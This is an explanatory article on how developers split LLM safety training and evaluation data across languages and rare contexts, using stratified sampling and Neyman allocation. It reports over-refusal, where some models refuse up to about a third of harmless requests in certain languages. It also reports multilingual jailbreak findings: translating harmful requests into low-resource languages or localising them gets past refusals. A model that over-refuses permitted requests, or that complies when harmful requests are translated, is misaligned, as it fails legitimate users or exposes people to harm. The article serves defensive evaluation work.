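# Allocating safety training and evaluation data across languages and rare contexts

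## What is being divided, and among what

Developers of large language models pay for two kinds of safety data: examples that train a model to respond safely, and prompts that test whether it does. People use these models in dozens of languages and for many purposes, and no developer can afford to cover all of them thoroughly. Developers therefore have to decide how many examples and prompts go to English, how many to Swahili or Bengali, and how many to situations that come up once in a hundred conversations or once in a hundred thousand. Survey statisticians have worked on a very similar problem since the 1920s and 1930s, when they asked how to divide a sample among groups of unequal size. The difficult question in both fields is how closely the budget should follow frequency. A rare language or situation may still deserve a large share of the money because the model fails there more often,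 because the failures do more harm, or because attackers seek it out.

### Training examples and test prompts

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, in a stage called pretraining. Its ability to decline a request for help with a poisoning, for example, comes mostly from a later stage called safety fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of safe responses or on preferences between a better and a worse response. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, note that models typically acquire their many languages in pretraining, while the safety stage uses data in fewer of them. A model can therefore be fluent in a language in which it has had almost no safety training.

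The RefusEU dataset shows what a single item looks like. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built it for twelve European languages in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. Each training item has a harmful question, a "chosen" answer that refuses, and a "rejected" answer that complies. Training pushes the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. A test item needs only the question. The tester sends it to the model, and a person or a judge model (a language model that labels other models' responses) marks the reply as safe or unsafe. RefusEU has 2,889 training items and 1,400 test items in each language.

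For each language, the team generated more than 100,000 candidate questions from translated seed examples. They kept only those that were in the right language and that two safety classifiers both labelled harmful. They then generated a refusal and a compliant answer for each remaining question, filtered the pairs, and audited 1,200 samples by hand. This left slightly more than 4,000 items per language. The process relied on translation software, safety classifiers and language-identification tools that work in Latvian. A developer can't assume that such tools will work in a language with much less text online.

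Human labour adds to the cost. Anthropic engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Many languages have no ready pool of such workers. Mustafa and Wu found that benchmarks (standard test sets) for low-resource languages frequently need several institutions and outside funding. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that most safety training methods depend on large annotated datasets, which do not exist for most of the world's languages.

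A model's measured safety depends on which cases the tester counts. The failure rate is the fraction of all cases in some group of uses in which the model responds unsafely. Most safety tests contain only harmful requests, so they measure the attack success rate, which is the failure rate on those requests alone. If one request in twenty is harmful and the model complies with a fifth of them, the attack success rate is 20 per cent, but the failure rate over all requests is 1 per cent (assuming the model never responds unsafely to a harmless request). Developers also test whether the model refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. Anthropic measures over-refusal separately from responses to harmful requests. It found that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused, though it gave undesirable responses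 to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

### Strata

A stratum is one of the non-overlapping groups into which a developer divides the uses of a model. The population share of stratum h, written W_h, is the fraction of all real use that falls in it, so the shares add up to 1. A stratum may be a language or a type of situation, such as a user describing thoughts of suicide or an automated agent handling somebody's payments. It may also combine the two, as with users describing thoughts of suicide in Korean.

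Each new way of dividing the data multiplies the number of strata. The RefusEU test set has 100 prompts for each of 14 categories of harm in each of 12 languages, which makes 168 strata and 16,800 prompts. Dividing these further by the ten styles of attack used would give 1,680 strata with an average of ten prompts each, far too few to conclude much about any one stratum.

The borders between situations, and between languages, are partly a matter of choice. There is no standard list of situations. *A Taxonomy of Safety*, a 2026 conference paper that tries to supply one, observes that existing benchmarks use different definitions and divide harms more or less finely. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 papers and found that the number of harm categories ranged from 1 to 44. Languages are also hard to separate, because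 many people mix two or more in one message, which Lemofouet and colleagues describe as a normal way of communicating in African settings. A developer therefore needs a rule for assigning each mixed message to a single stratum.

The term "low-resource language" also causes confusion. It refers to a language with little digital text and little annotated data, however many people speak it. Mustafa and Wu point out that Bengali is commonly called low-resource despite having roughly 230 million native speakers. They distinguish a shortage of text from a shortage of safety tests and a shortage of institutions able to build either, and a language can have one of these shortages without the others. Studies also set the cut-off differently. RefusEU puts Polish and Czech in its low-resource group alongside Latvian, and compares that group with English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.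 A developer therefore can't infer W_h from the label and has to get it from records of use.

### The existing supply leans towards English

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), the most familiar count of safety data by language, reviewed 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024 and found that 113, or 78.5 per cent, were in English only. Ten were in Chinese only, five were each in one other language, and 16 combined English with at least one more. One dataset covered 106 languages through machine translation from English, and the other 143 together covered 31.

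The datasets also skewed toward evaluation. Their makers intended 112 of the 144 for that purpose, and only six contained examples of good conversations written specifically for training. In any language, a developer can find test prompts to reuse much more easily than training examples.

A newer catalogue, *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), gives an even higher figure for English. Of the 195 safety benchmarks it lists from 2018 to 2026, 165 (about 85 per cent) are English-only and 170 are for evaluation only. The two counts can't be read as a trend because the catalogues evidently contain different things. Solanke has new benchmarks peaking in 2023 and falling by 18 per cent the year after, whereas Röttger and colleagues recorded 43 new datasets in 2023 and 59 in 2024. Together, the counts support a rough figure of four-fifths or more for English. However, both count datasets rather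 than prompts, and the datasets in the earlier review range from 40 prompts to 21.5 million, so the fraction of all safety prompts in English can't be inferred from them.

Research papers follow the same pattern. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 300 publications from the main family of computational linguistics conferences. It found six English-only safety papers and one other in 2020, and 118 English-only papers and 35 others in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much research as English. The team chose these conferences because it expected more linguistic variety there than at the big machine learning conferences, so the imbalance across the whole field may well be worse.

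Adding languages doesn't necessarily help the ones with the least data. Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed work beyond English and sorted languages into six classes by their digital resources. They found that 89.7 per cent of the datasets included a language from the richest class, while 7.7 per cent included one from the poorest. Mustafa and Wu found that low-resource languages were the main target of only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks they studied, compared with 9 of the 10 benchmarks of general ability. This suggests that collecting data in these languages is feasible and that safety researchers have done less of it. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares African languages by their presence in datasets and by how well current models handle them, in order to prioritise which should enter future safety benchmarks first.

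These counts cover only public material. Developers' private datasets could be more balanced, but the published evidence isn't very encouraging. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models whose developers had released a technical report. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but developers reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages for only five. More recently, *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists seven languages in the single-message safety tests: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

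### An invented example

In a made-up example, a developer divides all use of the model into four strata, three for languages and one for a rare context. The rare context could occur in any language, but for simplicity the language strata exclude it. The developer can afford 10,000 items, which may be test prompts or training examples, and an item costs the same in every stratum.

| Stratum | Population share (W_h) | Failure rate (p_h) | Contribution to overall rate (percentage points) | Part of all failures |
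|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60 | 1% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Other widely used languages | 0.30 | 2% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Low-resource languages | 0.09 | 10% | 0.90 | 39% |
| One rare context | 0.01 | 20% | 0.20 | 9% |
| All use | 1.00 | 2.3% | 2.30 | 100% |

The overall failure rate P is the average of the strata's failure rates, each weighted by its population share:

P = Σ W_h p_h = 0.60 × 1% + 0.30 × 2% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 20% = 2.3%

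In a million conversations the model fails 23,000 times. Low-resource languages account for 9,000 of those failures, more than any other stratum, although they make up only 9 per cent of use. English has nearly seven times as many conversations but produces 6,000 failures. The rare context has by far the highest failure rate but contributes the fewest failures, because so few conversations involve it. These rankings depend on the invented numbers. If the model failed in 6.7 per cent of low-resource conversations instead of 10, that stratum would contribute about as many failures as English.

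*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, recommends the same multiplication with types of harm as the strata. The fraction of prompts that a model fails to refuse is multiplied by the prevalence of that type of request in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8 per cent of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxicity. The second topic was also nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations. The products are about 1.1 and 6.9 per 100,000 queries, a sixfold gap. The method assumes that benchmark prompts resemble what real users send, but benchmark authors often write prompts to be difficult, so the absolute figures deserve less trust than the general point about prevalence.

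### What the division is for

There is no single best way to divide the 10,000 items, because a developer may want them for different purposes.

One purpose is to estimate the overall failure rate, 2.3 per cent. The natural starting point is to match the population's proportions, with 6,000 test prompts for English, 3,000 for the other widely used languages, 900 for low-resource languages and 100 for the rare context. The plain average of the results then estimates this rate directly. With a different split, the developer must weight each stratum by its real share. For example, with 2,500 prompts in each stratum, the developer should expect 825 failures, and the unweighted average would be 8.25 per cent, more than three times the true rate.

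Published scores often omit that step. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark in four languages, has 670 English prompts out of 2,680. On its scale, where 1 is safest, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall. The overall score is weighted as if a quarter of use were in English. If English made up 60 per cent of use, as in the invented example, and the other languages kept their relative weights, the overall score would be about 0.59.

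Another purpose is to estimate each stratum's failure rate separately. Allocating prompts in proportion to the population serves this purpose badly. With 100 prompts in the rare context, the estimate would typically fall between 12 and 28 per cent if the true rate were 20. The 6,000 English prompts would give the English rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point, which is more precision than most decisions need. Moving prompts from English to the small strata would make the small strata's estimates much more precise and the English estimate only slightly less so. Separate estimates can also reverse a comparison between models. Using earlier results for ten languages, Yong and colleagues found that ChatGPT had a better average harmlessness score than PaLM-2, Google's model of the time (85.6 against 82.2), but a worse score in its weakest language (62.6 against 70.1).

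Finally, the developer may want to lower the failure rates by training. What matters then is how many failures each additional example prevents, not how precisely the rates are estimated. Perfect safety in English would lower the overall rate from 2.3 to 1.7 per cent, while perfect safety in low-resource languages would lower it to 1.4. This favours training on low-resource languages, but the argument is incomplete because the table doesn't show how many examples either improvement would take. Training in one language can also affect others. An English training example may well change how the model behaves in Bengali, for better or worse, even though an English test prompt gives no direct information about the failure rate in Bengali.

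## How failure rates differ between languages

The invented example gave low-resource languages ten times the failure rate of English. In real models, the measured ratio varies widely. Some models fail many times more often outside English, some fail about equally often in every language, and some fail most often in English. Most of the figures below are attack success rates.

### Two studies from 2023

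The best-known figure comes from Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English instructions into twelve other languages, then tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on the English and translated versions. They translated the replies back into English and classified each as engaging with the harmful request, refusing it, or being unclear or nonsensical. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1 per cent of the English instructions, compared with 79 per cent for four low-resource languages combined.

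The 79 per cent rate combines four languages, counting an instruction as a success for the attacker if GPT-4 engaged with it in at least one of them. The separate rates were 53 per cent in Zulu, 43 in Scots Gaelic, 29 in Hmong and 16 in Guarani, an average of 35. These apply to people who write in their own language, while the combined rate applies to an attacker who can try all four. Rates in the other eight languages ranged from 0.6 per cent in Italian to 13 per cent in Bengali.

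The low attack success rate in Hmong is limited evidence of safety, since GPT-4's replies were often harmless only because it wrote the language badly. Two-thirds of its Hmong replies were unclear, and fewer than 5 per cent were refusals. Among the replies that either engaged or refused, GPT-4 engaged 86 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in Zulu. Improving its Hmong without improving its safety training could have raised the attack success rate.

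*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a test set that researchers still use. It has 315 prompts in each of ten languages. People translated the English prompts into the other nine languages, and native speakers checked a sample. Lemofouet and colleagues summarise the main result as harmful content being roughly three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Deng and colleagues distinguished unintentional exposure, where people asking in their own language meet weaker safeguards, from intentional attacks, where a malicious user adds an instruction meant to defeat the safeguards. This distinction matters for a budget because accidental exposure depends on how many people use a language, while a deliberate attacker can pick a language that almost nobody uses.

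### The gap in newer models

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya et al., 2026) reran MultiJail on 13 models, most of them from 2025 or 2026. On average, the models responded unsafely to 24.5 per cent of prompts in three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2 per cent in four high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). Three models account for the whole difference: Llama 3.1-8B, with a gap of 17.4 percentage points, EXAONE 3.5-7.8B, with 9.4, and Mistral Large 3, with 8.8. The average gap for the other ten was slightly below zero, and the gaps for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were all within half a point of zero.

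This is good evidence that the large gaps of 2023 are no longer typical, but the result is less uniform than Lee and colleagues suggest. They say the gaps for all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within one point of zero, yet their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8 points. Their significance tests are hard to interpret, because the 1.5-point gap for Qwen 3 (where low-resource languages were safer) is marked as significant but the 17.4-point gap for Llama 3.1-8B is not. MultiJail has also been public since 2023, and if developers have trained against its prompts, a small gap on those prompts may not hold for new ones.

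Developers' own reports don't fill this gap. For example, Anthropic's single-message safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview covered seven languages, but not Bengali, Swahili or Javanese.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other countries tested two older open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The tests covered ten languages, with up to 699 prompts in each, on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override the model's instructions. Human annotators judged an answer acceptable if it was both safe and relevant. The average acceptability rate was 85.1 per cent for one model and 73.7 per cent for the other, and the rate in every language was within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English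 rate.

Failure rates differ proportionally more than that range suggests. If 90 per cent of answers were acceptable in English and 78 per cent in another language, the second language would have more than twice as many unacceptable answers (22 per cent against 10). The figures also aren't attack success rates, because some of the prompts were harmless and answers had to be relevant to count as acceptable. For instance, off-topic and meaningless answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

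The ranking of the languages also changed with the type of harm. Vij and colleagues found that the models did worst on attempts to override instructions, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points on the same type of harm. The institutes used a single run for each language and few annotators, so small differences deserve little weight.

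### Sixty languages

In the widest comparison so far, *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) covered eight open-weight models and 60 languages. They turned 200 English requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, into templates with blanks in place of the harmful items. They then translated the templates and filled the blanks in the target language. Their dataset, MSafeTemp, also includes a smaller localised set, in which the blanks hold real groups, events or institutions from the language's own setting. To test over-refusal, they filled the same templates with harmless items. A judge model scored the answers.

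The table gives the results in per cent. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last is over-refusal.

| Model | English originals | English templates | Translated | Localised | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
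| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |

Olmo refused all 200 original requests in English but complied with 13.7 per cent of the translated prompts. Llama's compliance rate fell from 13.0 per cent on the original requests to 5.3 per cent on the translated prompts. Part of that fall was not due to language, because rewriting the requests as English templates lowered the rate to 8.0 per cent. The fair comparison for translation is therefore between 8.0 and 5.3 per cent. Qwen's rate stayed below 1 per cent throughout.

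The averages hide large differences between languages. Olmo's failure rate was 2.4 per cent in French and 25.8 per cent in Albanian. Apertus-v1.5's overall rate was only 1.9 per cent, but its rate was 15.5 per cent in Yoruba and 11.1 per cent in Hausa, compared with 0.1 per cent in German. Pooling all low-resource languages into one stratum would combine Hausa with Galician, where Apertus-v1.5's rate was 1.4 per cent. The amount of text available in a language doesn't reliably predict the failure rate either. Llama's rate was higher in Japanese (14.5 per cent) than in Swahili (10.5 per cent), although far more text is available in Japanese.

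The over-refusal figures suggest a partial explanation. Llama refused 0.7 per cent of harmless requests in both English and Japanese, two of the languages in which it was easy to attack. In Dutch it refused 27.8 per cent of harmless requests and complied with 0.4 per cent of harmful ones. Apertus-v1.5 refused 33 per cent of harmless requests in English, 3.1 per cent in Yoruba and none in Hausa. In these cases, much of the gap seems to come from how readily the model refuses any request, rather than how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The over-refusal rates are probably overstated, since human reviewers of a sample endorsed only 65 per cent of the "harmless" labels, but labelling errors would have to vary enormously between languages to produce differences this large.

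These differences affect how a developer allocates training data. If a model refuses almost nothing in Hausa, adding examples of refusals is an obvious remedy. But if it refuses more than a quarter of harmless requests in Dutch, more of those examples could make the problem worse, so the developer needs examples of helpful answers to harmless questions that look dangerous.

### How the test prompts change the gap

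Whether a given model is safer in English or in translation can depend on the prompts. On HarmBench, Gemma was slightly safer in translation. Neuwinger and colleagues also tested it on 500 requests from WildGuardMix in 44 languages, and its attack success rate rose from 0.8 per cent on the English originals to 3.2 per cent on the translated prompts. WildGuardMix requests have much more elaborate framing than those in HarmBench, which are mostly short and direct.

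Lee and colleagues found the same effect under closer control in their main experiment. They assembled 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive information, writing 496 themselves and taking 739 from an earlier benchmark, FORTRESS. Fluent Korean speakers translated the tasks. The researchers scored 14 models' answers from 0 to 100 by how much harmful content each contained, with more weight on the more dangerous kinds. Switching from English to Korean lowered the score by 10 points on average, contrary to the usual expectation that models are less safe outside English.

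People had refined many of these prompts by repeatedly testing them on American models. When Lee and colleagues reduced every task to a short, plain request, the average difference in compliance between English and Korean shrank to 0.9 points. That average combined opposite results. Five closed models (those available only through their developers' services) still complied less in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, while five open models not built specifically for Korean complied more in Korean, by 6 points. Those open models had seemed safer in Korean largely because the elaborate English prompts became less effective when translated.

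Attack prompts refined in English tend to exaggerate how unsafe models are in English compared with other languages, so a developer comparing languages needs some prompts that don't rely on wording refined in one of them. Models were also safer in Korean partly because they refused more requests overall. Some refused up to about twice as many harmless requests in Korean as in English.

### Separating the causes of a failure

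A model may have a high failure rate in a language because the language is difficult for every model, because that model had too little safety training in it, or because a handful of prompts are unusually effective at eliciting unsafe responses in it. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. They treated models as pupils, prompts as questions, and safe responses as correct answers.

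Zhang and colleagues sent the MultiJail prompts to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most models with several settings for how random the answers are, which gave 61 configurations. With ten attempts at every prompt in every language, they collected about 1.9 million responses. They then fitted this equation for configuration j, prompt i and language L:

P(safe) = σ( α_i [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] )

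The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50 per cent, large positive numbers give probabilities close to 100 per cent, and large negative numbers give probabilities close to zero.

- θ_j is the general robustness of the model, in whatever language.
- δ_jL is an adjustment for that model in that language. A negative value means that the model is less robust in the language than its general level implies.
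- β_i is the hardness of the prompt, which Zhang and colleagues estimate from English.
- γ_L is the difficulty that the language adds for all models and all prompts.
- τ_iL is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, after the other terms have accounted for what they can.
- α_i is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

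A made-up case shows how much the last kind of gap can matter. Suppose a model has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = 0, α = 1 and δ = 0. In English, the probability of a safe response is σ(2), or 88 per cent. In a language with γ = 0.7, about the largest language effect in the study, it falls to σ(1.3), or 79 per cent. If the prompt also has τ = 3 in that language, the probability falls to σ(−1.7), or 15 per cent. Most values of τ are much smaller than 3 (the median size is 0.46), but the hundred largest average 3.7.

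The data alone can't separate γ from τ. Adding 1 to γ for Thai and subtracting 1 from every Thai τ would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose 40 prompts that seem to behave similarly in all ten languages and hold their τ close to zero. They also assume that most other values of τ are small unless the data show otherwise. They choose the 40 prompts by a rule of thumb, and the results depend partly on the reference language. When they replaced English with other languages as the reference, the lists of the hundred largest gaps overlapped only moderately, though far more than chance would produce. The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the τ of any particular prompt.

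### Whether a language is the right stratum

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, or 6 of 16 when each model is counted once. This pattern was strongest in xAI's Grok models, which responded unsafely to 22.0 per cent of prompts in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues found that failure to understand the Bengali, Swahili and Javanese prompts explained very little of Grok's difference between languages. All the DeepSeek configurations were also least safe in English, while GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. On a second test set with different prompts, English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, with a different mix of models.

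If the ranking of languages by failure rate changes from one model to the next, developers can't all use the same list of high-risk languages. A developer can still divide the test by language, but has to re-estimate the failure rates for each model and probably after each major round of safety training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well different kinds of information predict which responses will be unsafe, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A language's failure rate, pooled over all the models, scored 0.531. The full equation scored 0.940, or 0.888 without τ. The score for language is low partly because the pooled data mix models with opposite patterns. For a single model such as Apertus-v1.5, knowing that a request is in Yoruba clearly helps predict whether the response will be unsafe.

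Dividing the results by type of harm as well as language doesn't solve the problem, because the two together explained only 8.2 per cent of the variation in τ. Most of the gap depends on the particular prompt and wouldn't show up in a table of languages by harms. The largest gaps were more common for theft and weapons than for discrimination, and in Javanese and Swahili than in the other languages. Even so, two Swahili requests about theft may differ from each other much more than the average Swahili request differs from the average English one.

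A model can fail at the same rate in two languages but on different requests. In a small example from the institutes' exercise, answers that were acceptable in English but not in Cantonese were about as common as the reverse. Most of these disagreements came from real differences in what the models wrote.

Languages are still worth keeping as strata, because a failure rate for Yoruba helps show how the model performs for people who use it in Yoruba. But each language needs a wide range of prompts, since twenty variations on one request would mostly measure that request's own τ. Repeated attempts are also more useful in some languages than in others. Zhang and colleagues found that models prompted in low-resource languages more often gave a safe answer on one attempt and an unsafe answer to the same prompt on the next.

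### Translated and localised prompts

A translated prompt usually keeps the people, organisations and laws of the original, but a user in Nairobi or Seoul is more likely to ask about local ones. Using local references in the HarmBench prompts lowered the average attack success rate for most models, as the table shows, but raised it for Apertus-8B from 10.1 to 12.2 per cent.

Localised prompts are useful mainly because they reveal failures that generic prompts miss, which average failure rates don't show. Neuwinger and colleagues compared local and generic items while keeping the wording around them fixed. The two versions caused failures about equally often, but on different requests. Of the requests that caused a failure in at least one version, only 40 to 45 per cent did so in both. About 45 per cent of the remainder did so only with the local items. These figures imply that a test with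 generic items alone would miss roughly a quarter of the requests on which the model can fail.

Localising prompts can change a model's compliance rate much more in individual languages than overall. In Hausa, Apertus-v1.5 complied with 11.1 per cent of the translated prompts and 38.6 per cent of the localised ones, although its overall rate barely changed.

One likely reason is that models recognise some dangers by name. In Lee and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.5 refused a request involving al-Shabaab, a well-known militant group, but treated a similarly structured request about a Korean criminal network as fiction. Llama 4 Maverick refused to help with smuggling from Mexico to the United States but answered the equivalent request about China and Korea. Lee and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate that such failures happen, so they can't be used to estimate how often.

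Test sets translated from English can miss local harms. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a model that, in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people, and a translated test set wouldn't contain a question about those products. Local law can also make a harmful request harmless. The Canadian team in the institutes' exercise found that a test of copyright violation involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked for Cantonese speakers in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016.

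Evidence is mixed on whether localised prompts are more dangerous on average. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, English prompts set in Korea produced less harmful answers than those set in the US in all 14 models. Averaged over both languages, moving the setting to Korea lowered the score by about 4 points. Lee and colleagues cite two other Korean benchmarks, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, with the opposite result, but these use different kinds of prompts, and KSAFE-MM also includes images. Developers should add localised prompts because they reveal additional failures, regardless of their effect on the average.

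Localised prompts also take longer to produce. The translators working with Lee and colleagues needed 10 to 25 minutes for a task without local references and 30 to 60 minutes for one with them. In a fixed number of hours, translators can therefore produce only about 40 per cent as many localised prompts as translated ones, and the developer has to decide whether the extra failures that localised prompts uncover are worth the loss of precision.

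### Predicting other languages from English

A model's failure rate in English is a poor guide to its rate in other languages, so testing other languages only when the English results look bad can miss failures, though it would save a lot of money. In the results on 60 languages, Qwen, GPT-OSS, Apertus-v1.5 and Olmo each complied with only 0.2 or 0.3 per cent of the harmful English templates, but their rates on translated prompts were 0.4, 0.4, 1.9 and 13.7 per cent respectively. The English results don't distinguish Olmo from Qwen. A high English rate isn't a reliable warning either, since Llama had the highest rate in English but a lower rate on translated prompts than Olmo and two of the three Apertus models. Across all eight models, the correlation between the English and translated rates is only about 0.3.

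Results from several languages are more useful than results from English alone. When Zhang and colleagues left out one language and predicted its responses from the other nine, their equation scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The score came mainly from information about which models were weak and which prompts were hard. Such predictions could help a developer choose which prompts to translate first, but to learn the failure rate in the missing language, the developer has to test that language. The number of prompts needed depends on how precise the estimate must be.

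## Measuring the overall failure rate: proportional and Neyman allocation

The developer in the invented example doesn't know that the overall failure rate is 2.3 per cent and has to estimate it with the 10,000 prompts. The way the developer splits the prompts among the four strata affects how close the estimate is likely to be.

### The estimate and its error

The developer draws n_h prompts at random from real use in stratum h and records the fraction that lead to an unsafe response, written p̂_h. Putting these fractions in place of the true rates in the earlier formula for P gives the estimate of the overall rate:

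P̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h

This estimate is right on average for any split, provided every stratum gets at least one prompt. What the split changes is how far a single estimate is likely to fall from the true rate. Statisticians measure this with the variance, which here is the average squared distance between the two:

Var(P̂) = Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h

S_h is the standard deviation of the results in stratum h, which measures how widely individual results spread around the stratum's average. The formula follows because the estimate for one stratum has variance S_h² / n_h, multiplying an estimate by W_h multiplies its variance by W_h², and the variances of independent samples add. *Stratified Samples* (2012) includes an extra factor for samples that take up a large part of a stratum, but with millions of conversations in each stratum, this factor is practically 1. The square root of the variance is the standard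 error, and about 95 per cent of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true rate.

A safety test has only two results, which the developer can score as 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. In that case

S_h = √( p_h (1 − p_h) )

When failures are rare, 1 − p_h is close to 1, so S_h is roughly the square root of the failure rate. If one stratum has ten times the failure rate of another, its S_h is only about three times as large. In the example, S_h is about 0.10 for English, 0.14 for the other widely used languages, 0.30 for low-resource languages and 0.40 for the rare context.

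The formula treats the population shares as known, and mistakes in them can cause more error in the estimate than a small sample does. Suppose low-resource languages made up 12 per cent of use rather than 9, and English 57 per cent rather than 60. The true overall rate would be 2.57 per cent, but a developer using the incorrect shares would get about 2.3 per cent, no matter how many prompts the test contained.

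### Neyman's rule

The obvious way to split the prompts is proportional allocation, n_h = nW_h, where n is the total number of prompts. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history published by Canada's statistical agency, Arthur Bowley set out this method in 1926. Adding one prompt to stratum h lowers the variance by about W_h² S_h² / n_h², which equals S_h² / n² under proportional allocation. An extra prompt in low-resource languages lowers the variance nine times as much as one in English, and an extra prompt in the rare context lowers it 16 times as much. The developer can lower the variance further by moving prompts out of English until an extra prompt would have the same effect in every stratum.

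A Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for minimising something under a constraint, gives the exact stopping point. The developer wants the smallest possible variance with sample sizes that add up to n, and so writes

L = Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h + λ( Σ n_h − n )

Setting the derivative with respect to each n_h to zero gives

−W_h² S_h² / n_h² + λ = 0, and therefore n_h = W_h S_h / √λ

Since λ is the same for every stratum, the best sample sizes are proportional to W_h S_h:

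n_h = n × W_h S_h / Σ W_k S_k

The sum in the denominator runs over all strata. With this split, the variance is (Σ W_h S_h)² / n, the lowest possible for any split.

The rule is called Neyman allocation after Neyman, who presented it in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), but Alexander Tschuprow had derived it in 1923, as Neyman acknowledged in a 1952 note. According to Kadane's *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* (2005), historians have since found the idea in an 1883 paper by Gram.

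Neyman was considering a practical case in which a Warsaw institute surveyed the Polish working class by sampling districts. Some districts had many workers and others had few, and Neyman thought it unreasonable to sample the same percentage of both kinds. But he also advised against dropping the districts with few workers, because together they might contain as many workers as the rest, and those workers' families might live quite differently.

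### The example worked out

The table shows how four ways of splitting the 10,000 prompts compare.

| Allocation | English | Other widely used | Low-resource | Rare context | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.156 |
| Proportional | 6,000 | 3,000 | 900 | 100 | 0.147 |
| Halfway between proportional and Neyman | 5,249 | 3,083 | 1,467 | 201 | 0.135 |
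| Neyman | 4,499 | 3,165 | 2,035 | 301 | 0.133 |

Compared with proportional allocation, Neyman allocation gives English about 1,500 fewer prompts, more than doubles the number in low-resource languages and triples the number in the rare context. English still gets the most prompts. Proportional allocation would need about 12,200 prompts to match this precision, so Neyman allocation saves about 2,200.

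A simple random sample of 10,000 conversations, ignoring the strata, would give a standard error of 0.150 points. Equal allocation is worse, and proportional allocation is only slightly better. Stratifying by language and context helps so little because the stratum only weakly predicts whether a response will be unsafe. Even in low-resource languages, nine in ten responses are safe.

Strata can help far more if they separate likely failures from likely successes. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) estimated an image classifier's accuracy on a range of tasks while labelling only a small part of each dataset. They grouped images by how likely the classifier was to be right, based on its own confidence or a stronger classifier's. Stratified sampling was ten times as efficient as simple random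 sampling on some tasks but gave no gain on others. A developer could do the same within each language, for example by separating requests that a lightweight filter marks as dangerous from the rest.

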